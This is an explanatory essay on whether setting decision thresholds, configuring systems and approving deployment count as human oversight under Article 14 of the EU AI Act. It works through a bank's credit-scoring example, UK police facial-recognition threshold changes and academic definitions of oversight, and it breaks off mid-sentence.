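# Configuration, Decision Thresholds and Deployment Approval as Human Oversight under Article 14 of the EU AI Act

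## Article 14 and the choices made before an AI system is used

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while the systems are in use. The Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its parts begin to apply on different dates.

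Much of a high-risk AI system's effect on people results from decisions made before it is used, such as the score an applicant needs to get a loan. It is unsettled whether making those decisions counts as overseeing the system. Article 14 does not apply yet, so no court has had to decide whether anyone complies with it.

### High-risk systems, providers and deployers

The Act sets duties for AI systems according to the risk they pose. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, describes four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring, and the lowest covers the many systems that pose little or no risk. High-risk systems are legal but must meet the Act's strictest requirements.

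An AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. Under Article 6(1) and Annex I, it is high-risk if it is a product, or the safety component of a product, that EU product law already covers and that an outside body must assess before sale. This includes some medical devices. Under Article 6(2) and Annex III, classification depends on what the system is used for. Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. Credit scoring that can lead a lender to refuse someone a loan falls under essential services.

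Both routes depend on the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes, including its context and conditions, in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation.

The provider is the person or organisation that builds an AI system, or commissions someone else to build it, and then markets it or brings it into use under its own name. The deployer is whoever uses an AI system under its own authority, except in personal, non-professional activity. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives the full definitions alongside the law. One organisation can be both, such as a company that builds a recruitment tool and uses it to screen its own applicants.

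### A bank and its credit-scoring system

Suppose a bank (the deployer) buys a credit-scoring system from a software company (the provider). The system uses an applicant's income, debts and payment history to produce a score between 0 and 1,000. People at the bank have many decisions to make before the first real application arrives.

They have to configure the system, which means setting its operating parameters for a particular use. These parameters determine which data sources the system draws on, how it treats someone with no credit history, and whether it passes some applications to staff.

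The decision threshold is the score at which the output changes from one result to another. If the bank sets it at 600, an applicant with 600 points gets the loan and an applicant with 599 is refused. Moving the threshold changes the result for everyone whose score lies between the old value and the new one, and it reduces one kind of error but increases another.

Someone must also decide whether the bank may use the system and, if so, for which purpose, on whom and under which conditions. This decision is called deployment approval. For example, the bank's risk committee might approve the system for consumer loans of up to €20,000 but not for mortgages, on condition that a team checks the refusal rate every month.

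From then on, the system processes real cases, a period known as runtime. It might score 10,000 applications a week, and nobody at the bank has to look at any of them unless the law or the bank's own rules require it.

### The five paragraphs of Article 14

The European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces the law as it stood on 27 July 2026. Paragraph 1 requires developers to design and build high-risk systems, including the interface between person and machine, so that people can effectively oversee them "during the period in which they are in use".

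Under paragraph 2, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both when the deployer uses the system as intended and when someone misuses it in a way the provider could reasonably have foreseen. Oversight matters most for risks that remain despite the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on data quality and accuracy. For the bank, one such risk might be that a system that passed its tests still refuses creditworthy people with irregular incomes.

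Under paragraph 3, the oversight measures must be in proportion to the risks, the system's level of autonomy and the context of use. They come in two types, and the law accepts either one or both:

- measures that the provider builds into the system before it goes on the market, where that is technically feasible. The software company could program the system to return no score when income data are missing.
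- measures that the provider identifies before the system goes on the market and that the deployer then carries out. The company could instruct banks to have a trained employee look at every score within 20 points of the threshold.

In both cases the provider works out the measure in advance, but the two types differ in who puts the measure into effect. A measure of the second type may well be something people do at runtime.

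Paragraph 4 turns to the people who do the overseeing. The provider must supply the system in such a way that they are able, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor its operation, so that they can detect and deal with anomalies and unexpected performance;
- to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what an automated system says;
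- to interpret the output correctly;
- to decide, "in any particular situation", not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- to intervene in its operation, or to halt it safely with a stop button or something similar.

Paragraph 4 lists abilities that the provider must make possible, but it does not itself require anyone to use them in a given case. The words "as appropriate and proportionate" also mean that the abilities an overseer must have can vary between systems. For example, a stop button serves a different purpose on a surgical robot than on a credit-scoring system.

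Paragraph 5 is much stricter but covers only remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. Article 14 sets no equivalent rule for credit scoring.

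### The deployer's part

Article 14 mostly concerns how providers design and supply a system. Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign human oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support (European Commission, *Article 26*). At the bank, an employee who understands the scores but has no power to change a refusal would lack the necessary authority.

Article 26(3) leaves the deployer, here the bank, free to organise its own staff and resources when it carries out the oversight measures that the provider has indicated. The bank could assign oversight to loan officers, a central risk team or both, but it must still follow the provider's instructions for use.

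Article 26(5) also requires deployers to monitor the system's operation. A deployer with reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, even when used according to the instructions, must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, and must suspend use. A bank or other financial institution that is subject to EU rules on internal governance fulfils the monitoring duty by complying with those rules, but it must still assign human oversight to competent people with authority under Article 26(2).

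### Three readings

These provisions allow at least three views of what the bank has to do. The views differ in how much human activity they require at runtime.

On the broad reading, configuring and approving a system in advance can be enough to satisfy Article 14. This reading is based on paragraph 3, under which the provider sets the oversight measures before marketing the system and may rely only on measures built into it. If competent people at the bank have studied the system, chosen the threshold and approved its use with suitable limits, they may already have overseen it, even though nobody monitors the daily refusals.

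The runtime reading starts from paragraph 1's reference to the period of use. On this reading, people must be able to monitor the system and intervene while it runs, and choices made in advance are only one part of oversight. The bank would need someone who can notice, for example, a sudden run of refusals for applicants from one town, find out why, reverse the wrong ones and stop the system if necessary, though that person would not have to open every file.

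Under the output-by-output reading, a person must examine each output. This reading is based on the power to override the system "in any particular situation", since it is hard to override a score without seeing it. A loan officer would read each application and its score before the bank replied to the applicant. At 10,000 applications a week and five minutes each, this would take about 830 hours a week, or some 21 full-time employees. Under the broad reading, the same bank might need only a committee that meets once a quarter.

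### When the rules apply, and to which systems

In 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules. It did so through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. Article 14 and Article 26 now apply from these dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as credit scoring and recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
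| Annex I products and their safety components | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Union cited the late arrival of technical standards and guidance and the slow creation of national authorities as its reasons. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has published for this purpose, is presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one such standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published by then. The others were still in development, so providers had no harmonised standard on human oversight to follow.

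The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14 or Article 26. Its list of amendments skips from Article 11 to Article 17 and from Article 25 to Article 27. However, some of its other changes affect where or how Article 14 will apply.

The most important of these for the bank concerns older systems. If the provider placed a system on the market before the date of application, the Act's high-risk rules apply to it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption also covers later copies of the same type and model, so if the software company sells its first copy in 2027, a bank that buys an identical copy in 2029 may never come under Article 14 or Article 26 for that system. A bank that only moves its threshold has arguably not changed the design, though the amendment does not mention settings. Providers and deployers of older systems intended for public authorities must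 comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change.

For products in Section A of Annex I, which include medical devices, the Commission can limit specific requirements in Articles 9 to 15, including Article 14, where sectoral law already gives equivalent protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases. The Omnibus also exempted machinery from direct application of the high-risk requirements. The Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

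The Omnibus also softened Article 4, on AI literacy. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Article 26(2) still requires the bank to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training.

### The Commission's guidelines

In May 2026 the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Joe Duball of the privacy association IAPP reported in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* that the Commission had missed an initial deadline in February.

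Under the Commission's draft, a system does not move to a lower class because a person takes the final decision. As the law firm Arthur Cox summarises the draft, human involvement has no effect on classification because it cannot change the purpose or the area for which a provider intends a system. heise's *Brussels Orders Algorithms* likewise reports that a provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk class by adding a requirement for human intervention. The bank's credit-scoring system therefore stays high-risk even if a loan officer signs every decision. High-risk systems must have human oversight, which Article 14 governs.

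That settles when oversight is necessary, at least in the Commission's view, but not what kind is enough, and all three readings are compatible with the draft. The guidelines deal only with classification, and the Commission promises separate ones on the requirements for high-risk systems and the duties of providers and deployers. Since the Omnibus, the Act has provided for Commission guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, which cover both human oversight and the deployer's duty to assign it.

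The classification guidelines were still a draft in early December 2026. The consultation closed on 23 July, a month later than first planned, and the Commission intended to adopt the final text by the end of the year, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy. No guidance on Article 14 itself had appeared. Such guidelines do not bind the courts, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

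## What setting a decision threshold controls

The bank's credit-scoring system refuses applicants with fewer than 600 points only because the bank set the decision threshold at 600.

### Two kinds of error

In statistics, a "positive" is a case that a system flags, which here is an applicant it marks as likely to default (fail to repay the loan). A true positive is a refused applicant who would have defaulted. A false positive is a refused applicant who would have repaid, and a false negative is an applicant who receives a loan and defaults.

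Suppose that 10,000 people apply in a week and that 1,000 of them would default. With the threshold at 600, the system flags 700 of the future defaulters and 800 of the good payers:

| | Would default | Would repay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 700 | 800 | 1,500 |
| Accepted | 300 | 8,200 | 8,500 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

The true positive rate, the share of defaulters that the system catches, is 70%. The false positive rate, the share of good payers that it flags, is 800 out of 9,000, or 8.9%. Because good payers outnumber defaulters nine to one, even a small error rate among them produces many wrong flags. Only 700 of the 1,500 flags, or 47%, are right, so more than half of the people the bank refuses would have repaid.

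If the bank raises the required score, it refuses more applicants who would default and more who would repay. If it lowers the score, it refuses fewer of both. To reduce both kinds of error at once, the bank needs a system that is better at telling the two groups apart.

### Choosing the threshold by cost

Refusing so many good payers can still be the cheapest policy, depending on what each error costs. Let p be the probability that an applicant will default, c_FP the cost of refusing a good payer and c_FN the cost of accepting a defaulter. A refusal is a mistake only if the applicant would have repaid, which has probability 1 − p, so refusing costs (1 − p) × c_FP on average. Accepting costs p × c_FN on average. Refusing is therefore cheaper when

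p × c_FN > (1 − p) × c_FP,

which rearranges to

p > c_FP/(c_FP + c_FN).

If the bank loses €500 in profit on each good payer it refuses and €2,000 on each defaulter it accepts, the costs are in a ratio of 1 to 4 and the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. The bank should refuse anyone whose risk of default exceeds 20%, even though almost four in five applicants just over that line would repay. If a score of 600 corresponds to a 20% risk, the bank has set its threshold correctly by this rule. Its errors then cost €1 million a week, compared with €2 million if it accepted everyone.

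Someone has to decide what the two costs in the rule should include, because repayment data cannot settle that question. The €500 covers only the bank's loss, but a refused good payer may have to borrow elsewhere at a higher rate or go without a car needed for work. Suppose the risk committee accounts for this by doubling the cost of a wrongful refusal to €1,000. The threshold rises to 2/(2 + 4), a risk of about 33%. If 600 applicants a week fall between the old and new thresholds, and 150 of them would default, the bank lends to 450 more good payers and 150 more defaulters each week. The change makes the bank €75,000 a week worse off on the original costs, but is an improvement of €150,000 a week on the revised ones.

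The rule also assumes that the system is calibrated, which means that its probabilities match actual default rates. Among applicants to whom it assigns a 20% risk, for example, about 20% default. A system can rank applicants well and still be badly calibrated. If it states twice the true risk for everyone, the order stays the same, but a bank that refuses applicants with a stated risk above 20% is refusing those with a true risk above 10%. A system can also be calibrated for applicants as a whole but not for a particular group. It might assign a 25% risk to people with irregular incomes, of whom only 12% default, and understate the risk for salaried staff. The bank would then refuse many creditworthy people with irregular incomes because of a threshold that looks correct on average.

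### A fixed threshold in changing conditions

Now suppose the economy improves and the share of applicants who would default falls from 10% to 5%. The bank leaves the threshold at 600, and the system's error rates stay the same. It catches 70% of defaulters, but there are now only 500 of them, so it flags 350. It also flags 8.9% of the 9,500 good payers, or about 844. Only 29% of the roughly 1,194 flags are correct, down from 47%.

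The 20% threshold also no longer corresponds to a 20% risk of default. There used to be one defaulter for every nine good payers, and there is now one for every nineteen, so the odds of default at any given score have fallen by a little more than half. An applicant whose risk the system puts at 20% now has a true risk of about 11%. To keep refusing only applicants whose true risk exceeds 20%, the bank would have to recalibrate the system or raise the threshold to a stated risk of about 35%.

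This kind of change, often called drift, can be hard to notice. The team that checks the bank's refusal rate every month would see it fall from 15% of applications to 12%. Defaults among borrowers would fall from 3.5% to 1.7%. The number of good payers refused would rise from 800 to 844 a week, even though both rates appear to have improved.

### Sending a middle band to human reviewers

A bank can also use two thresholds. It could accept everyone whose risk of default is below 10%, refuse everyone above 60%, and have loan officers decide the cases in between. The provider's instruction imagined earlier, to look at every score within 20 points of the threshold, would create a similar but narrower band.

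Suppose that 7,700 of the 10,000 weekly applicants fall below 10%, 500 above 60% and 1,800 in the band. At five minutes per application, reviewing the band takes 150 hours a week, or fewer than four full-time employees, compared with 21 to read every application. If the cases in the band are harder and take 15 minutes each, reviewing them would take 450 hours, and the saving would be smaller.

The band should be wider the more errors reviewers prevent. Suppose that a review costs €5 and prevents one in forty of the errors the bank would otherwise make. For an applicant whom the bank would otherwise accept, with a default risk of p, the review saves 1/40 × p × €2,000 on average, which exceeds €5 when p is above 10%. For an applicant whom the bank would otherwise refuse, it saves 1/40 × (1 − p) × €500, which exceeds €5 when p is below 60%. These are the two limits given above. If reviewers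 prevented one error in ten, the band would stretch from 2.5% to 90%. If they prevented only one in eighty, no review would be worth its cost. Trials of this kind of triage give some idea of which figure is realistic.

A band sends staff the cases where the system's prediction is uncertain, so they miss confident predictions that are wrong. If the system is calibrated, up to 200 of the 500 people above 60% would have repaid, and no loan officer opens their files. Whether the bank may refuse them automatically also depends on data protection law, which the EU's Court of Justice applied to credit scores in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment.

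### The match threshold in UK police searches

Police leaders in the UK raised a system's decision threshold in 2024 and reversed the change a month later. The case shows what a choice of threshold does, but it has no bearing on what Article 14 requires because UK law, not the AI Act, governs the system.

In retrospective facial recognition, police compare a still image of an unknown person, such as one from a security camera, with photographs of people they have detained. Forces run around 25,000 of these searches a month through the Police National Database, against some 19 million custody photographs, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the system. The software gives each comparison a similarity score and returns the photographs that score above the match threshold. Here a false positive is a returned photograph of the wrong person, who may become a suspect as a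 result.

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, commissioned the country's measurement institute to test the software. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes searches with photographs of 401 volunteers against a database of about 180,000 custody photographs. In 3,513 searches the database also held a photograph of the volunteer. In another 3,914 it did not, so any photograph the software returned was a false positive. The false positive columns below give the share of these 3,914 searches that returned at least one photograph:

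| Match threshold | Right person found | False positives, all | False positives, Black women | False positives, white women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

When the threshold is lowered from 0.85 to 0.75, the system finds the right person in about two more searches per hundred. But the false positive rate rises from 0.2% to 13.1%, and for images of Black women from 1.2% to 38.5%. The extra errors mostly affect people in the database who resemble the person in the image, and the laboratory found that these people usually belong to the same demographic group as that person.

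At a threshold of 0.80, the system produced false positives almost 100 times as often for Black women as for white women, a ratio the press reported widely. The exact ratio is uncertain because the test included only 82 white women with about ten searches each, so a rate of 0.1% amounts to roughly one false positive. However, the laboratory found the difference between white subjects and Black and Asian subjects statistically significant. At 0.70 the ratio falls to about five, even though far more people in every group come up as false positives.

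Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false positives in this test but not the differences between groups. At that threshold, the system found the right person in 98% of searches for Asian subjects, 91% for white subjects and 87% for Black subjects. Missed matches also harm people when police are trying to identify a missing or dead person.

The results may not carry over directly to police work. The volunteers' photographs were generally good, while real images can be blurred or badly lit, and the real database is about 100 times as large. The demographic mix of the searches also affects who appears among the false candidates. At a threshold of 0.70, with equal numbers of images from each group, Black women made up 37% of the top-ranked false candidates. When the laboratory reweighted the images to match arrest figures, their share fell to 9%, and white men became the largest group at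 29%.

A threshold also does not transfer from one algorithm to another. The Metropolitan Police in London uses a different system on live cameras, with a threshold of 0.6. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, only 10 of its 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were false, even though the threshold is lower than 0.80.

### How the police reset the threshold

The Home Office received the laboratory's first findings in March 2024, according to a minister's parliamentary answer (Jones, 2026, *Police*). Wilding and Boffey described what followed in December 2025 for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, drawing on internal police documents. According to their article, *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, then ordered a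 higher threshold, and the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. The council reversed its decision the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer investigative leads. It acknowledged in its own documents that the higher threshold had greatly reduced the bias.

At 25,000 searches a month, the change would reduce the number of searches returning a possible match from 14,000 to 3,500. These figures count every search that returned a photograph, whether or not it showed the right person, so the 10,500 lost results were not necessarily good leads. If the right person was in the database in 15% of searches, nearly all the lost results could have been false. If the right person was there in a third of searches, and the old threshold found nearly all of them, the higher threshold must have removed more than half of the correct matches. Nobody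 has published the figure needed to tell which is closer to the truth, so the evidence for the bias is much stronger than the evidence for the lost leads.

The Home Office and the council refused to tell the journalists which threshold the police now use. The Home Office says that, at the operational setting, the system returns the right person in over 99% of searches when the database contains that person. In the laboratory's test, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the differences in false positives are large.

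The Home Office responds that a trained operator and then an investigating officer must look at every possible match, and that police treat a match as intelligence, not evidence. Wilding and Boffey found that, as of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody knows how many people the police had questioned by mistake. A lower threshold makes the human checks more important because it leaves more of the sorting to people.

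The police inspectorate has since examined how well the checks work. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, summarises the inspectorate's November 2026 findings. UK police made 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, compared with 56% in 2024, though the two figures may not cover the same set of searches. The inspectors found that some officers relied too heavily on possible matches without checking them sufficiently, and that police did not always record their searches.

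Outside bodies had little chance to challenge the setting. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias only the week before, some 20 months after the Home Office received the first findings.

The police could change the software as well as the threshold. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the tested version dates from 2020 and that its maker has updated it several times since. The Home Office has bought a new algorithm, which it says can run at settings with no significant differences between groups, and expected to start using it in 2026. Such an algorithm would still need a suitable threshold. In 2023, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met police use of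 facial recognition*, a scientist from the laboratory told MPs that another police system began to show bias against Black people at low thresholds, though he believed the police did not use those settings.

In November 2026 the government announced plans for a law on police use of such technology. The plans, set out in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), include an independent body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asked how technical and operational standards would emerge and who would judge whether a particular use is effective and acceptable.

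### What the person setting the threshold cannot see

Whoever sets a threshold has more influence over the pattern of errors than anyone who handles individual cases. A loan officer can correct one refusal at a time, while the risk committee can turn 450 wrongful refusals a week into loans by changing the threshold. The change also shifts harm from one group to another. A strict lending threshold protects the bank but harms applicants who would have repaid, just as a low match threshold gives the police more leads but harms people whose photographs are in the database.

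But the committee works with rates and totals, and some errors are visible only in an individual file. For example, an applicant might score 590 because another lender has recorded a stranger's unpaid debt under her name. Lowering the threshold to 590 would get her a loan, along with everyone else who scores between 590 and 599, but it would not correct her record. Someone with the same error and a score of 540 would still be refused. Somebody has to look at her file or listen to her complaint to find the mistake.

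The committee also cannot see drift when it chooses the threshold, in this case because the drift has not happened yet. The bank can follow the people it lends to, but it does not normally learn whether those it refused would have repaid, so in practice the 800 good payers in the first table are an estimate. The bank could improve that estimate by lending to a small random sample of applicants below the threshold and seeing how many repay, though this would lead to some extra defaults. A committee that did this every quarter would have a reason to move the threshold when the economy changed, but it still would not know about the stranger's debt.

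## What makes a person an overseer

Suppose three people at the bank have some power over the credit-scoring system. An analyst chose the threshold of 600 before the system went live and has since moved to another department. A risk manager reads the system's logs once a month and changes the threshold if necessary. A duty manager can stop the system today. The AI Act requires human oversight but does not define it, so we cannot tell from its text alone which of the three is an overseer. Researchers in philosophy, law and psychology have proposed definitions, but the analyst does not fit any of these definitions well.

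### Gates and switches

Writers on AI often describe a person as "in the loop" or "on the loop", but they use these terms loosely. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, point out that "human in the loop" can mean someone who labels examples for a system in training, or a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. They define the terms causally, by whether the process would still produce an output if the person did nothing.

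A person is in the loop if a decision would not take effect without their action. Baum and Laux compare this role to a gate. For example, a loan officer is a gate if no decision leaves the bank until she clicks "approve", even if she clicks without reading.

A person is on the loop, and acts as a switch, if the output would appear without their action but they can prevent, change or override it. The officer would have this role if the bank's refusals went out at six every evening unless she cancelled them.

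The two arrangements can look almost the same to the officer. A scale of automation from 2000 puts them one level apart: at level 5 the computer acts if a person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux regard this step as a change in kind. If the officer falls ill, no decisions go out when she is a gate, but all of them go out unchecked when she is a switch.

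A person's role also depends on the process. Baum and Laux describe a self-driving car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but chooses its own route around traffic. The driver is a gate for lane changes and a switch for the route. A loan officer could likewise be a gate for applications in the middle band, which wait for her decision, and a switch for those the system decides alone.

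In Baum and Laux's view, oversight is always the work of a switch. Someone whose approval the process needs is part of that process, and may approve everything out of habit. This is surprising, because a bank where an officer signs every decision appears to have more oversight than one where nobody does. (Baum and Laux read Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, as asking for a gate, and Article 14 as asking for a switch.)

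An officer who reads every file carefully and rejects bad scores still counts as an overseer under the taxonomy. She is a gate for the bank's decision but a switch for the score, because the system produces the score whether or not she reads it. Baum and Laux accept that one person can hold both roles, but they warn that she is then checking a process she helps to run, which risks automation bias and conflicts of interest. They suggest adding an independent overseer at a higher level, or designing the software to show where her judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

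### Before, during and after a decision

Baum and Laux distinguish three modes in which a switch can act. In the synchronous mode, a person watches the system in real time and can intervene at once, as the duty manager can. In the asynchronous mode, a person reviews what the system has done and changes how it will treat later cases, as the risk manager does each month. In the anticipatory mode, a person sets limits before the system operates, as the analyst did when she chose the threshold.

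A slow review can still be synchronous if it comes before the decision takes effect. For example, the bank might hold its refusals until Friday and have someone check the whole batch before the letters go out. That person can change a particular applicant's result, whereas the risk manager and the analyst can only change the process that produces the results. Baum and Laux treat the anticipatory mode as a different kind of control from the other two. The analyst has to judge whether the range of decisions the system can make is suitably limited, not whether any one decision was acceptable.

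Every design choice limits what a system will later do, so this category could easily take in all of engineering. Baum and Laux therefore require three features, which must occur together:

- The choice targets a live decision process. They count a process as live throughout the provider's runtime, which lasts from the product's first deployment until its withdrawal.
- The choice is meant for a specific deployment, such as the bank's consumer loans, and not for the system's behaviour in general.
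- The person can inspect how the system behaves and revise the choice. Baum and Laux consider this feature the most important, and they class a choice that nobody can revisit as design.

The software company's decision to train its model on ten years of loan records counts as design because the company did not make that decision for any one bank. The threshold of 600 has all three features, as long as the person who chose it can change it later. If other banks already use the product, the threshold falls within the provider's runtime even when the analyst sets it weeks before her own bank's first application. Whether the law measures the period of use in this way is a separate dispute.

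Baum and Laux illustrate the anticipatory mode with a car that brakes automatically in an emergency. The car brakes too fast for the driver to intervene synchronously. But someone who can adjust the system's sensitivity or the distance at which it reacts, perhaps within a legal range, influences in advance what the car will do. The setting involves a trade-off much like that of the bank's threshold, since a more sensitive car avoids more collisions but also brakes unnecessarily more often.

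The comparison is imperfect because a car leaves the factory with a default sensitivity and will brake even if the driver never changes it, while the bank's system may have no default threshold. If the system cannot refuse anyone until the bank enters one, the analyst's first choice looks more like a gate than a switch. A later change from 600 to 620 is clearly corrective, since the system would otherwise have kept using 600.

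### Prepared to monitor and intervene

Baum and Laux define a human overseer as someone with both the preparation and the position to "consciously monitor operations" and to step in when needed, so that the risks from the AI fall substantially. An untrained employee who knows the password to the control panel is therefore not an overseer, and neither is a trained expert without access. Baum and Laux acknowledge that there is no objective standard for "safe enough", so how large a reduction counts as substantial remains open.

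Anticipatory involvement does not fit this definition easily. An overseer has to be able to monitor, but Baum and Laux describe a person in the anticipatory mode as not monitoring while the system processes the bank's cases. They claim only that anticipatory involvement counts as oversight when the person meets the definition. The analyst reads no logs and can no longer change the threshold, so she cannot monitor or intervene. She therefore does not meet the definition, even if she chose the threshold well.

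On a strict reading, conscious monitoring means monitoring while the system runs, so setting limits in advance could support oversight but never amount to it. On a more lenient reading, a person can also monitor by inspecting logs between periods of use. The lenient reading fits the rest of the taxonomy better, because nobody can sensibly revise a threshold without looking at its effects. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) take this view in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, a theory of AI agents in which a person fills the anticipatory role only by inspecting and revising as well as setting limits. They draw on Thomas Sheridan, who divided the supervision of automated machines into planning the task, teaching it to the machine, monitoring, intervening and learning from the result, of which the analyst did only the first two.

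If the lenient reading is right, the analyst could have been an overseer without changing her first decision, had she stayed, read the logs and kept the power to change the threshold. Making her choice early would not rule her out, because each of the risk manager's changes also sets a limit in advance, for the coming month. Other people can still revise the threshold, but that does not make the analyst an overseer, because the overseer is then whoever is prepared to revise it.

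Baum and Laux want their taxonomy to be useful beyond the EU and do not try to interpret the Act's terms, so a court could define oversight differently. But their definition is close to the Act in one respect, because someone who has left the job would have trouble showing the authority that Article 26(2) requires.

### Changing the deployment as an intervention

Researchers from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law worked out another definition at a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people must monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when their professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. "Deliberate" means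 that an organisation has explicitly given someone the job and trained them for it. The EDPS, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, also describes human oversight as a person's active involvement in monitoring.

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers. Real-time overseers halt, change or override individual outputs before they cause harm. Systemic overseers look for patterns over days or weeks, and may recalibrate or retrain the system or change how people work with it. Compliance overseers enforce the law and contracts.

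In one of their worked examples, a hospital uses AI to look for bleeding in brain scans. The radiologist who reads a scan can override the AI's finding for that patient. Senior radiologists and safety staff review the system's performance every week or month, and after incidents. They can recalibrate it, suspend it or restrict its use, for instance to certain groups of patients. In another example, clinicians review data from automated insulin pumps every quarter and adjust the treatment settings.

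Configuration and deployment approval are therefore among the tools of oversight, at least when people use them in response to what they have observed. Suppose that the bank's risk committee sees too many wrongful refusals among people who want to borrow more than €10,000, and withdraws approval to use the system for loans above that amount. This is a systemic intervention and an act of oversight. If the committee had set the same limit before the system processed any applications, the limit would have been a precaution that preceded oversight, because the committee would not have been responding to any monitoring. A trial run on real applications would make the distinction less clear, since the committee would have some behaviour to observe before giving full approval.

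Gaube and colleagues also allow an organisation to spread oversight across several people. The analyst could set the threshold, a monitoring team could watch the results and the committee could order changes. The bank would then have oversight even though the analyst was not an overseer. But when people share a task, each may assume someone else is doing it. The researchers noticed this risk in their hiring example, in which an AI system scores recorded job interviews. A hiring manager checks whether the AI is suitable for each applicant, a technician watches scores across groups, and compliance officers judge whether a reported pattern is unfair. Writing down the roles and decision thresholds showed that responsibility could become diffuse between two of the appointed overseers.

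The Dagstuhl researchers tried their framework on four such cases that they wrote themselves, which shows that people can apply it but not that it prevents harm. The framework's similarity to Baum and Laux's definition is not independent support, because Baum and Laux both helped write the framework.

### Oversight or control

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, instead distinguish oversight from control. They use "control" for operational measures that people or systems take before or during use to prevent failures. "Oversight" covers review after the event, along with policy and governance work. They base the distinction partly on research into company boards, where control is the power to start, limit or end an action, and oversight is watching what others do.

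In these terms, the analyst exercised control when she set the threshold, as does the duty manager when stopping the system. The risk manager oversees the system when he reads last month's logs. When he then changes the threshold, he uses a control to prevent the next failure. Manheim and Homewood accept that oversight cannot prevent anything without a control of this kind.

Manheim and Homewood's distinction shows that the analyst can contribute to safety without overseeing anything. But the Act uses "oversight" more broadly than they do. Article 14 lists overriding an output and stopping the system among an overseer's abilities, and Manheim and Homewood would call both "control". Their terminology therefore cannot show that the Act excludes thresholds from oversight.

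They also acknowledge that the label can depend on where one draws the boundary of a system. An inspector at the end of a production line may be overseeing the machines, or may be one component of a system that includes them. Baum and Laux have the same difficulty with their loops. In both cases, a bank could relabel a role without changing what anyone does.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

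A person can hold the position of an overseer and still do little good. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and argue that an overseer is effective only if four conditions hold:

- Causal power: the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work provides none.
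- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and to know what would reduce it. Perfect knowledge is not necessary.
- Self-control: the person can decide on a course of action and carry it out. Someone whose mind wanders during a long, dull shift may lose this ability.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to other interests. A racist who oversees university admissions could use the power to override in order to do harm.

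Most of these conditions have a counterpart in the Act. Sterz and colleagues link causal power to the abilities in Article 14(4) to override and stop the system, and epistemic access to the abilities to understand it and interpret its output. Automation bias threatens both epistemic access and self-control. Fitting intentions have almost no equivalent because the Act regulates people's actions rather than their motives.

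Effectiveness is a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on the context. The three people at the bank have different strengths:

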